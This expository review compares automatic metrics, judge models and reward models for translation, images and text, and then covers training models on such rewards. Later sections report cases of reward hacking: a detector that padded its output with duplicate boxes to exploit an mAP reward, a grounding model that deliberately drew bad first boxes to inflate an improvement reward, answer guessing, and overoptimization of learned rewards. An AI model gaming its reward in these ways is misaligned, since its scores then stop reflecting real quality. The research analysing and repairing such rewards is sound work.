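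Even when both images come from the same prompt, a scoring model can pick the preferred one by recognizing the better generator. In MMRB2's text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro matched the human choice 79.7% of the time when the images came from different generators and 70.4% when they came from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. The same-generator figures are the better guide for choosing among one generator's outputs.

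### Vector graphics

The same shortcut affects a study of vector graphics in *RULER* (Ran, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Vector graphics are pictures drawn from code that describes shapes. The study used 900 of them, made by three language models from 300 prompts. Ten annotators divided up the images and scored each from 0 to 100, and three reviewers then changed scores they found unreasonable. The judge model, GPT-5-mini, scored the same images using a written rubric that covered several aspects of quality.

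| Score | Spearman correlation, all 900 images | Pairs for the same prompt ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with the rubric | 0.79 | 88% |
| Aesthetic score | 0.61 | 77% |
| CLIPScore | 0.55 | 76% |

(The last column converts the gamma statistic in *RULER*, which is Kendall's tau with ties left out, into pairwise accuracy.)

CLIPScore does far better here than in the other recent tests, where it got 51% to 62% within prompts. One likely reason is that many pairs contrast a good drawing with a poor one, since the drawings came from Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model when the study began, and two much smaller Qwen3 models. GPT-5-mini with the rubric has a large lead, but the study doesn't test it on several drawings by the same model. The study also has no results for GPT-5-mini without a rubric, so it doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the rubric.

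### Image editing with an example picture

In reference-based image editing, the user supplies a picture to change, a second picture to take something from, and an instruction such as "replace the pot in the first image with the board game in the second". The second picture, called the reference, is part of the request rather than a ground truth, and many different edited images could satisfy the request. A score for such edits is therefore reference-free in the sense used for captions and translations.

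Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *R²LR*, trained a reward model for this task on a judge model's labels, which they corrected using 20,000 human-scored edits. The reward model rates each edit on its use of the example picture, obedience to the instruction, preservation of everything else, and visual quality. On 1,000 held-out pairs, its ranking accuracy averaged 77.2% across these four aspects, counting only cases where people had given the two edits different scores. Three versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.1% to 56.4%.

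The scoring rule exaggerates this lead. The judges gave whole-number scores from 0 to 5, so they often rated two edits the same, and each tie counted as a mistake. One open judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, got 24.3%, well below chance. R²LR's scores are continuous and almost never tie. Huang and colleagues also report accuracy over all pairs, counting a predicted tie as correct when people had also tied the two edits. By that measure, R²LR leads the best commercial judge by only 59.4% to 54.9%.

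R²LR's lead also depends on the aspect being judged. On pairs without human ties, it agreed with the human choice about the use of the example picture 74.3% of the time, compared with at most 48.4% for the commercial judges. On preserving the rest of the image, R²LR scored 84.0% and the best version of GPT-5.6 scored 81.7%, but GPT-5.6 did slightly better when ties counted.

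## Text evaluated with and without a reference

One evaluator may agree with people more often than another because of its network, its training data or its access to a reference. Researchers can run the same evaluator with and without a reference to isolate the reference's effect, as the caption audit did with its judge models. Larger tests of this kind use translations and answers to questions.

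### Machine translation

The WMT translation competition also tests metrics. Its organizers collect translations from many systems, have people rate them, and check how well each metric agrees with the ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 language pairs, with output from about 20 systems for each. Professional translators wrote references for 14 of the pairs from scratch instead of correcting machine output.

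For two language pairs, annotators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They marked each stretch of text that contained an error and recorded the error's type and whether it was minor or major. A minor error generally subtracts 1 point and a major one 5, so a translation with one major and two minor errors scores −7. For the other 14 pairs, annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA). They marked errors and their severity but not their type, then gave a score on a slider from 0 to 100, where 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good".

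Lavie and colleagues measured agreement on single passages using the tie-calibrated accuracy proposed by Deutsch and colleagues, comparing only translations of the same passage. For whole systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for how certain each ranking is. Suppose a test of whether system A is better than system B gives a p-value of 0.02 with human ratings and 0.30 with a metric's scores. The metric gets 1 − (0.30 − 0.02) = 0.72 for that pair of systems. A metric whose scores contain no information about the systems gets close to 0.5.

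Three evaluators took part both with and without a reference. These are their averages over the 14 language pairs:

| Evaluator | Systems, with reference | Systems, without | Passages, with reference | Passages, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET and CometKiwi (2022 versions) | 0.709 | 0.526 | 0.539 | 0.484 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.539 | 0.524 |
| TASER | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.549 | 0.499 |

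CometKiwi is the reference-free version of COMET. It was trained on the same human ratings but is built on a different language model, so the reference may not account for the whole gap between the two metrics. MetricX-25, a trained metric, and TASER, which prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3, allow cleaner comparisons because each uses the same underlying model with and without a reference.

The reference helps in every case, but by very different amounts. Without it, TASER loses 0.050 on single passages and only 0.013 on systems, perhaps because many of its errors on passages average out over a test set. MetricX-25, by contrast, loses more on systems than on passages.

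CometKiwi scored 0.526 for ranking systems, barely better than having no information. Lavie and colleagues included two control metrics that each lack something needed to judge a translation. One uses only the source text, so it can't distinguish between translations of the same passage, and it scored 0.509. The other uses only the translation, so it can't check whether the meaning is right, but it beat CometKiwi on both systems (0.572) and passages (0.494).

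Simple comparisons with a reference did surprisingly well on single passages. YiSi-1, which matches words by their vectors much as BERTScore does, scored highest at 0.558. chrF, which counts runs of characters that two texts share, scored 0.554. Even BLEU, at 0.543, did better than the best evaluator without a reference, GEMBA-v2, at 0.533. But when the task was to rank systems, GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 without a reference, higher than BLEU's 0.770 with one.

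These results differ from those of earlier years. CometKiwi was one of the best reference-free metrics in 2022, and trained metrics had recently outperformed word matching. Gehrmann writes that reference-free evaluation has improved greatly in recent years but still performs worse than reference-based metrics, citing the WMT results of 2019 and 2024.

The 2025 gap isn't directly comparable with those earlier gaps, because the organizers used longer passages that were harder to translate and covered a wider range of languages. Lavie and colleagues list these changes as possible causes of the unusual ranking but don't consider it explained. They ruled out their choice of statistic for comparing systems as a cause, since ordinary pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same results.

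### When the reference is poor

A reference-based metric treats everything in the reference as correct. Suppose a leaflet says that a drug "is not safe for children under six", and the human reference translation leaves out "under six". A translation that includes the age then loses points for the extra words, while one that also leaves it out gets a perfect score.

Random mistakes in the references partly cancel out over a large test set, but systematic biases don't. If the human translator follows the source word for word, systems that do the same will score higher. A translator who creates a reference by correcting a machine translation may also keep much of the machine's wording, which gives that system an advantage.

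This problem became more pressing in 2026, when WMT (2026) switched to references that were either corrected machine translations or selected from automatically generated translations. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) built references of the second kind for 16 language pairs, ten of which had no reference with any human involvement. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under several prompts. Reference-free metrics then scored the candidates, and a program picked one for each document.

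An early version of this program combined the rankings of MetricX-24 and a larger CometKiwi. It picked a translation in the wrong language for about 145 documents. Of the 198 documents to be translated into Kazakh, it picked another language for 54, nearly always Russian, because the metrics scored fluent Russian higher than correct Kazakh. Comparing the candidates with a Kazakh reference would probably have caught most of these errors, since a Russian translation shares few words with a Kazakh one. Kanojia and colleagues instead added language identification and a penalty for the wrong language, which removed all of these errors.

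The metrics were also tested against human ratings from 2025. Among 1,409 translations that people had rated best for their passage, the ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.50 with MetricX-24 and 0.07 with CometKiwi. These translations are of different passages, so the correlations don't directly show how well a metric chooses between two translations of the same passage. In pairwise comparisons, the three metrics tested agreed with people only 56% to 58% of the time.

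The finished references still worked well for ranking systems. On 1,363 passages that also had a human translation made from scratch, chrF ranked 30 systems with a tau of 0.83 using the machine-made references and 0.82 using the human ones. Over all 16 language pairs and 38 systems, the machine-made references gave a tau of 0.63.

The quality of the references varied a lot. When the program picked a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, people rated it within 2 points of the strongest competing systems on the 100-point scale. When it picked one by an open model specialized in translation, the rating was 14 to 17 points lower. Mediocre references may be enough to separate good systems from bad ones, but they are riskier when the systems are close in quality. GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the references, got the highest chrF score of any system but came eighth in the human ratings.

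### Judge models with and without an answer

A judge of translations can always check them against the source text, but a judge model grading an answer to a factual question may be given only the question. If the model can't answer the question itself, it may not detect that a confidently worded answer is wrong.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how reference answers affect judge models' grading. People labeled 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect. The questions came from existing datasets and a new, difficult set that the researchers created. Judge models then graded the responses with no reference answer, with one written by a person, or with one written by a model.

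Judges that could answer a question correctly were much better at grading other models' responses to it. Overall accuracy can hide poor grading on the questions a judge can't answer. Suppose a judge can answer 80% of the questions and correctly grades 95% of the responses to those, but only 60% of the responses to the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 88%.

A reference answer that a judge model writes for itself is likely to be wrong on the questions where a reference would help most. Correct answers written by people avoid this problem. With high-quality references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human labels more often than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written references.

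**VerifyBench** measures the effect of references on reasoning problems. Yan and colleagues collected questions with known answers from 41 sources and had 22 models answer 8,000 of them. At least two people checked each response selected for annotation, and another settled disagreements. The final test has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. The answers are divided equally among numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple-choice selections and short texts. An evaluator must decide whether each response is correct, so guessing would score 50%.

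| Judge model | With reference answer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 55.4% |

A judge given the reference mostly has to compare two answers, rather than work out the solution or find a mistake in the response. This is why Qwen3-4B with the reference is more accurate than Qwen3-235B without it, although the larger model has nearly 60 times as many parameters.

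Comparing an answer with a reference also takes some skill. Llama 3.2 3B scores only 61% even with the correct answer in its prompt. GPT-4o scores about 93% overall but 78% on equations. The rule-based program math-verify scores 86% on numbers but only 52% on short texts, where the same answer can be worded in different ways.

Yan and colleagues also ran reward models without references, counting how often each scored the correct response to a question above the incorrect one. General reward models were right 62% to 70% of the time, and specialized ones reached 78%. One general model got 93.3% on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, but only 63.5% on VerifyBench. Evidently, a model that is good at predicting which response people prefer isn't necessarily good at recognizing a correct answer.

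For a harder version of the test, five judge models checked about 1.45 million responses, and Yan and colleagues sampled from those that split the judges three to two. People then labeled the sample. Gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B, a model trained to check answers, tied for the best accuracy at 87.9%.

Of the 1,000 responses in this version, 709 are wrong, so a program that rejected everything would score 70.9%, only slightly below GPT-4o's 72.6%. The five judges that selected the responses were bound to score low because only two or three of them could be right about any one response, which limits their average accuracy to about 60%.

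### Metrics and reward models as separate fields

Translation researchers were testing metrics against human ratings every year long before reward models for chatbots became common. Gehrmann argues that reward-model research has made little use of this work and has repeated some of its mistakes. The InstructGPT paper, for example, did not cite earlier research on training text generators with metrics as rewards, and did not evaluate its own reward model.

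Gehrmann measured the separation by taking up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and searching the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for words such as "metric" or "reward". Citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total, while almost 40% of the works cited in reward-model papers belonged to their own field. The keyword test is crude, since a paper on translation quality estimation may never use the word "metric". But the fields also differ in which conferences they cite. Reward-model papers mostly cite work from machine learning conferences, while metric papers cite a more even mix.

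Two small experiments show what this separation can cost. The first uses RewardBench-M, a test of reward models that includes choosing the better of two translations. Its makers concluded that the difficult pairs called for more sophisticated methods, but they hadn't tried any translation metrics. Gehrmann ran the 2022 version of CometKiwi, which has 550 million parameters, on these pairs:

| Evaluator | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
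|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

CometKiwi is the best of the three on translations into Chinese and close to the best on those into German, but much worse than GPT-4o on those into English. It averages 68% over the four directions, compared with 72% for GPT-4o. That is enough to justify including a small, three-year-old metric in the comparison, but not replacing the larger models with it.

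The WMT results show the same pattern for single passages, where CometKiwi scored 0.484 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.489, but GPT-4.1 was far ahead at ranking systems. Small evaluators have remained competitive, judging by the subtitle of the 2026 findings, "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", which is listed in the program on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page.

The second experiment uses SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgments of summaries in several languages. Gehrmann asked judge models whether each of 7,793 summaries was supported by its source article. A metric fine-tuned on SEAHORSE's training data had a Pearson correlation of 0.59 with the human answers, while no judge model exceeded 0.50. Neither the metric nor the judge models used a reference summary, so the experiment compares fine-tuning with prompting.

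The fine-tuned metric had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of ratings it had to predict. Gehrmann also notes that quirks in the annotations may have hurt the judges' results. The judges' yes/no answers matched the human ones 70% to 74% of the time, and human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, which suggests that they relied on similar features of the text. Gehrmann concludes that it is still unclear whether judge models now perform as well as specialized metrics on this task, and points out that other studies have found that judges perform better.

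Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods and test each other's models, but not to merge. One reason is that a metric should measure a clearly defined quality that means the same thing in every organization, while a reward model for a chatbot also has to reflect its developer's policies, such as which requests to refuse. A public benchmark may therefore be a poor test of how well the reward model works.

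Another reason is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If developers trained and evaluated their systems with the same metric, scores could improve just because the systems had learned to exploit the metric's flaws. Relying on a few shared benchmarks would carry a similar risk for the whole field.

Lavie and colleagues looked for this effect among translation systems that had been tuned to raise metric scores. When they recalculated agreement on a narrower selection of systems, it rose from 0.681 to 0.747 for MetricX-25 without a reference but only from 0.727 to 0.749 with one, nearly closing the gap between the two versions. This suggests that a reference can make a score harder to exploit, but not reliably. COMET also uses a reference, and its agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while agreement for chrF hardly changed.

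## Training models on reference-based scores

A score can closely match human judgments of existing outputs and still fail as a training reward, because the model may learn to produce new outputs that score higher than they should. The risk is greater when the reference is one of many good answers, as with text, than when it is the only correct answer, as with a box around an object.

### BLEU and CIDEr as rewards, 2015 to 2020

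A language model normally learns by predicting each next word of an existing text. When it generates text, it has to continue from its own earlier words, including any mistakes, and it never did this in training. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. They also judged the trained models by scores such as BLEU, which next-word training doesn't directly optimize.

Starting in 2015, researchers tried to solve both problems with reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole sentence, a program scores it against the reference, and training makes high-scoring sentences more likely. Gehrmann lists uses in translation, summarization, and image and video captioning, with word-matching scores like BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr as rewards.

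Training was often unstable. One score for a whole sentence doesn't show which words contributed to it, so the updates varied a lot from sample to sample. The models also learned to produce relevant words without forming fluent sentences, which raised the score without improving the text. Researchers responded by mixing the reward with ordinary next-word training or adding hand-written rewards. According to Gehrmann, the problem shrank considerably when researchers replaced word matching with metrics that compare meaning.

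### Comparing candidates within a group

Most of the recent experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model generates a group of candidates, often eight, and each candidate's score becomes an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four candidates have BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Advantages depend on how scores compare within the group, so it doesn't matter that BLEU is low for nearly all long answers. But scores of 0.19, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.21 give the same advantages, so when candidates are about equally good, chance differences in wording can affect training as much as real differences in quality do in other groups. If all the scores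 are equal, the model learns nothing from the group.

Scoring every candidate takes time, but Filipek's version of BLEU, which runs on the same processor as the model, is up to 40 times faster than a standard program.

### BLEUBERI: agreement with users

In 2025, Chang and colleagues tested whether BLEU could replace a reward model in training chatbots. They first measured BLEU's agreement with people on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. The prompts had no reference answers, so the researchers had other language models write some.

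| Score | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B (a very small model) | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

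The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model. With 889 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so BLEU with five references is close to the reward models but probably a little worse. Chang and colleagues left out ties, which makes the task easier for every score.

The references were usually longer than the answers, so BLEU's brevity penalty favored longer answers, as users often did. But references can be too long. Gemini's were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's, and Chang and colleagues suggest that the many unmatched words obscure the useful differences. Neither the brevity penalty nor the word matching alone agreed well with users' preferences.

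BLEU also seems to measure something that reward models don't, since averaging the two scores, after putting them on the same scale, gave higher agreement than either alone.

On a larger set of 18,219 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, but did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same answer can be written in many ways.

### BLEUBERI: training results

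Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts, mostly for writing tasks, that already had reference answers. People wrote 45% of these references, and language models wrote the rest. The researchers kept the 5,000 prompts on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores, and trained three models on them with GRPO. The table shows average scores on four chatbot benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

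| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU as the reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

(Llama had already had supervised training on all 50,000 prompts, because the original model could barely follow instructions.)

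The random rewards show that the gains from BLEU don't come only from the algorithm. BLEU trails the reward model by 1.3 and 2.4 points on the Qwen models and leads it by 0.6 points on Llama, and it runs up to 48 times as fast.

Supervised training, which imitates the same references word by word, beat GRPO with a BLEU reward on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama when both methods ran for the same number of steps. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the two methods use computation so differently, but these averages give little reason to prefer a BLEU reward to longer supervised training.

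The choice of prompts made a large difference. In a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, training on the 1,000 prompts with the lowest initial BLEU gave an average of 45.3. A random 1,000 gave 40.7, and the easiest 1,000 gave 33.4, slightly below the untrained model.

Two people also compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 prompts, without knowing which was which. One found the BLEU-trained version's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, the other in 52.5%. This is weak evidence of equal quality. The figures include ties, and the second person preferred the reward-model-trained version's answer in the remaining 47.5% of cases. The raters agreed only moderately with each other, and both were co-authors, though they hadn't helped set up the comparison.

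In an automatic check of claims against web search results, the BLEU-trained model was more accurate than both alternatives on two sets of questions and level with the model trained with the reward model on a third. It also showed no sign of the earlier fluency problems. After training, 27% of the 7B version's answers and 52% of the 3B version's opened with "Certainly!". BLEU is unlikely to have rewarded this, since fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, and training with the reward model had a similar effect with "Sure!".

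### Where the judgment comes from

One objection to using BLEU as a reward is that its standard of quality comes from the reference. BLEU's agreement with users was over 72% when a strong model wrote the reference and 60.9% when a weak one did. Developers had trained the strong models partly on human preferences, so a BLEU reward that uses those models' references still relies indirectly on preference data, even though it doesn't need a reward model.

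The objection doesn't fully explain the training results, however. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts with references from different writers:

| References | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| The original mix of human and model answers | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

References from the small Llama model worked almost as well for training as Claude's, while those from Gemini, which ranked first on Chatbot Arena at the time, hardly changed Qwen's performance. These results suggest that the reward doesn't mainly pass on the writer's judgment, since stronger writers didn't reliably produce better students. Length is again the likely cause of Gemini's result, because its references averaged 670 tokens (words or pieces of words), while training cut Qwen's answers off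 at 512. Qwen therefore often couldn't match the references, however well it wrote.

### Follow-ups to BLEUBERI

Later comparisons have been less kind to BLEU. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, trained two Qwen models on 10,000 prompts with GPT-4o-mini's answers as references. These are the averages on five benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
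|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| BLEU as the reward | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Supervised | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style from references | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Training on BLEU still helps a lot, but it is 5 to 6 points behind training on the reward model instead of 1 to 2. One likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts at random, whereas BLEUBERI worked best on hard prompts. They also used a newer reward model.

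The last row shows that the weakness lies more in BLEU than in the use of references. For this reward, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that an answer should cover, then picks out the reference's keywords for each point. These keywords make up about 15% of the reference's text. As in ROUGE-L, a program finds the longest sequence that the answer and the reference share, but it compares only keywords. It then divides the length of that sequence by the length of the longer keyword list. If the reference has "Yangtze, overfishing, dams" and the answer has "Yangtze, dams, overfishing", the score is 2/3. An answer with "Yangtze, overfishing, dams, dams, dams" scores 3/5, whereas it would score 1 without the repetition. Other small programs check style, such as length and formatting.

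*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compares a published BLEUBERI version of Llama-3.1-8B with a model trained using a reward model. The BLEUBERI version scored about 13 points lower on average. The two models differ in more than their rewards, so this gap is weaker evidence than Jiang and colleagues' direct comparison.

Replacing BLEU with a metric that tolerates synonyms doesn't reliably help. In Chang and colleagues' tests, a BERTScore reward did about as well as a BLEU reward. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used BERTScore to train a model that reconstructs a text from another model's internal activations. After training, the average BERTScore had hardly changed, and the reconstructions preserved slightly less of the source's gist and detail. Training on a judge model's verdicts about gist or detail improved both, even though BERTScore fell.

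### IoU as a reward for finding objects

A vision-language model can locate an object by writing the coordinates of a box as text. Supervised training teaches it to reproduce the annotator's numbers, and a wrong digit counts as wrong whether the box is off by one pixel or by half the image. IoU gives more credit the closer the box is to the annotator's.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-RFT*, added up three rewards:

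reward = average IoU + average confidence reward + format reward

The program matches each predicted box with a reference box and sets the pair's IoU to 0 if it is below a threshold. The model outputs a confidence c for each box. The confidence reward is c for a matched box and 1 − c for an unmatched one, so it is highest when the model gives high confidence to matched boxes and low confidence to unmatched ones. The format reward is for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required layout.

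Suppose the model draws one box with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9, plus a stray box with a confidence of 0.6. The average IoU is 0.4 and the average confidence reward is (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65. Without the stray box, they would be 0.8 and 0.9, so extra boxes lower both averages. But the averages include only predicted boxes, so a model that perfectly outlines one of five dogs in a photograph still gets the maximum score.

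The gains over supervised training were large, especially for the smaller model. The first two tests below use mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects the model finds with how many of its boxes are right. The third uses IoU multiplied by 100.

| Test | Model | Untrained | Supervised | Visual-RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight categories, four training images each | Qwen2-VL-2B | 19.6 | 25.2 | 40.6 |
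| | Qwen2-VL-7B | 43.0 | 44.1 | 54.3 |
| Categories not in the training data | Qwen2-VL-2B | 9.8 | 13.6 | 31.3 |
| | Qwen2-VL-7B | 26.3 | 25.7 | 35.8 |
| Objects that take reasoning to identify | Qwen2-VL-2B | 26.9 | 28.3 | 37.6 |
| | Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.4 | 39.1 | 43.9 |

Liu and colleagues report larger improvements because they compare with the untrained model. Some of the gain may also come from the reasoning the model writes before its answer, which the reference boxes don't contain.

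The advantage persisted in the extended version of the study but was smaller. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-RFT++*, trained models on ten images for each of 48 categories and tested them on 17 others. The 2B model reached 27.9, compared with 16.7 for supervised training, and the 7B model reached 32.3, compared with 26.9. When they varied the reward, a matching threshold of 0.5 worked best, since a lower one accepts poor boxes and a higher one leaves too few matches to learn from. Halving the weight of the IoU reward lowered mAP from 47.4 to 44.0 on the eight-category task with eight images each, and halving the confidence or format reward lowered it slightly less.

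*VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used plain IoU plus a format reward to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a simpler task, finding the one object that a phrase describes. The training phrases described appearance and position. On a standard set of new phrases of the same kind, training with the IoU reward raised accuracy from 88.7% to 90.6%, while supervised training left it unchanged. On a harder test that requires reasoning, such as finding the goalkeeper in a soccer picture, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.1% with the IoU reward and fell to 54.8% with supervised training.

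Plain IoU also avoids a problem with hit-or-miss scoring. If all eight candidates in a group have an IoU below 0.5, a hit-or-miss reward gives each of them 0 and the model learns nothing. Plain IoU still distinguishes 0.1 from 0.4. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, makes this point and reports a run in which the reward rose from 0.32 to a peak of 0.88. *DVGBench* (2026) still uses thresholds for drone photographs, giving one point for an IoU above 0.5 and another for coordinates within 10 pixels of the reference. It also compares the model's interpretation of an indirect request with an explicit description written by a person, and this reward mattered even more than the rewards for the box.

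### How superfluous boxes gamed a detection reward

Shen and colleagues ran into a problem when they moved from one object to prompts that listed several kinds, some of them absent from the picture. The reward was mAP, and the standard program for computing mAP skips any category that has no reference box in the image. If the picture shows a dog but no cat, a box labeled "cat" therefore doesn't lower the reward.

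The model learned to list boxes for everything in the prompt, many of them duplicates, and its answers grew much longer. Shen and colleagues repaired the reward by multiplying it by a penalty:

penalty factor = min(1, number of reference boxes / number of predicted boxes)

With two reference boxes and ten predicted ones, the model keeps only a fifth of its mAP.

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | mAP on COCO photographs | Score on OVDEval (harder descriptions) |
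|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.2 | 25.5 |
| Supervised | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| mAP reward | 11.8 | 21.7 |
| mAP reward with the penalty | 21.1 | 31.0 |

Training on the gamed reward left the model worse than no training, even when measured by mAP, because the COCO test has the model look for all 80 categories and averages over the whole set, so false boxes do lower the score. With the penalty, the model began to identify which objects were present before drawing any boxes. But avoiding extra boxes also made the model more cautious, and precision (the share of boxes that are right) improved more than recall (the share of objects found) in all three model sizes tested.

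### When a ground-truth reward can still be hacked

*What Broke & Why* argues that IoU is hard to game because overlapping the true box is nearly the same as finding the object. The program only has to reject malformed boxes, such as one whose right edge lies to the left of its left edge. Most known failures fit this view, because they came from what developers had built around IoU.

In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model draws a box and then corrects it. One version of the reward was the improvement in IoU from the first box to the final one. Improving from 0.6 to 0.7 gave a reward of 0.1, while improving from 0 to 0.7 gave 0.7. After some training, the model learned to draw first boxes with an IoU near zero. The full method measures improvement against a baseline IoU computed before training, which the model can't lower, and also rewards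 a good first box.

Rewards for quantity encourage similar behavior. *Thinking with Blueprints* (2026) rewards a model for listing the objects relevant to a question, and caps this reward so that the model doesn't pad its list. Loose IoU thresholds can also let a model stop improving while its bounding boxes are still mediocre. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes raising the threshold during training as a remedy.

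A model can match the reference answer without reasoning as intended. A box is hard to guess, but a model that picks one of four options without using the picture will be right a quarter of the time, and more often if the wording of the question gives away the answer. The survey lists such guessing as a main form of reward hacking in vision-language models. Asking the model for evidence helps only if the evidence is checked well. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that rewarding keywords in the evidence can create new shortcuts, while checking whether the meaning of the evidence fits the image reduces hacking. Jiang and colleagues' keyword reward could in principle be exploited in a similar way, because a bare list of the right words in the right order would get full marks for content, and only the style checks guard against this.

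For tasks with many good solutions, a reward for resembling the reference can do harm without any hacking. Visual-RFT++ also trains a model to write short programs that rotate, crop or brighten a damaged picture before it answers a question about it. Liu and colleagues tried several rewards for the code and scored the final answers by their word overlap with the correct ones:

| Reward for the code | Answer score |
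|---|---|
| Untrained model | 32.1 |
| None | 35.6 |
| Any code in the right format | 50.7 |
| Code that runs | 51.3 |
| Code similar to a reference program | 28.4 |

When the model was rewarded for writing any code at all, 86% of its programs performed the intended kind of operation, even though the reward didn't require them to be useful. The stricter reward penalized working programs that differed from the reference, and the model ended up worse than before training.

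## Training models on learned rewards

Training a model on a learned reward changes its outputs, so the reward model soon scores images or texts unlike those in its own training data. This can lead to overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the outputs peaks and then falls.

### Measuring overoptimization

Tracking true quality throughout training would take more human ratings than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of text responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

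They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases, they measured how far the responses had moved from the initial model's by the KL divergence, which is the average over the new responses of

log(probability of the response now / its probability under the initial model)

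A KL divergence of 4 means that a typical response has become about e⁴, or 55, times as probable. For best-of-n sampling, the value follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gain in the gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit:

best-of-n sampling: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

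The coefficient α represents the benefit of moving toward higher proxy scores, and β represents how quickly overoptimization reduces that benefit. Both depend on the method, the size of the reward model, and the amount of data.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n sampling is largest at d = α / (2β) = 2, where R = 2 · (1 − 0.5) = 1. This is a KL divergence of 4, or n = 147. Choosing from more than 147 responses would make the final response worse on average, and at d = 4 (about 24 million responses) the gain would be zero. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

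Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More data also helped, though the proxies were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A common safeguard, subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward, only made training stop earlier on the same curve.

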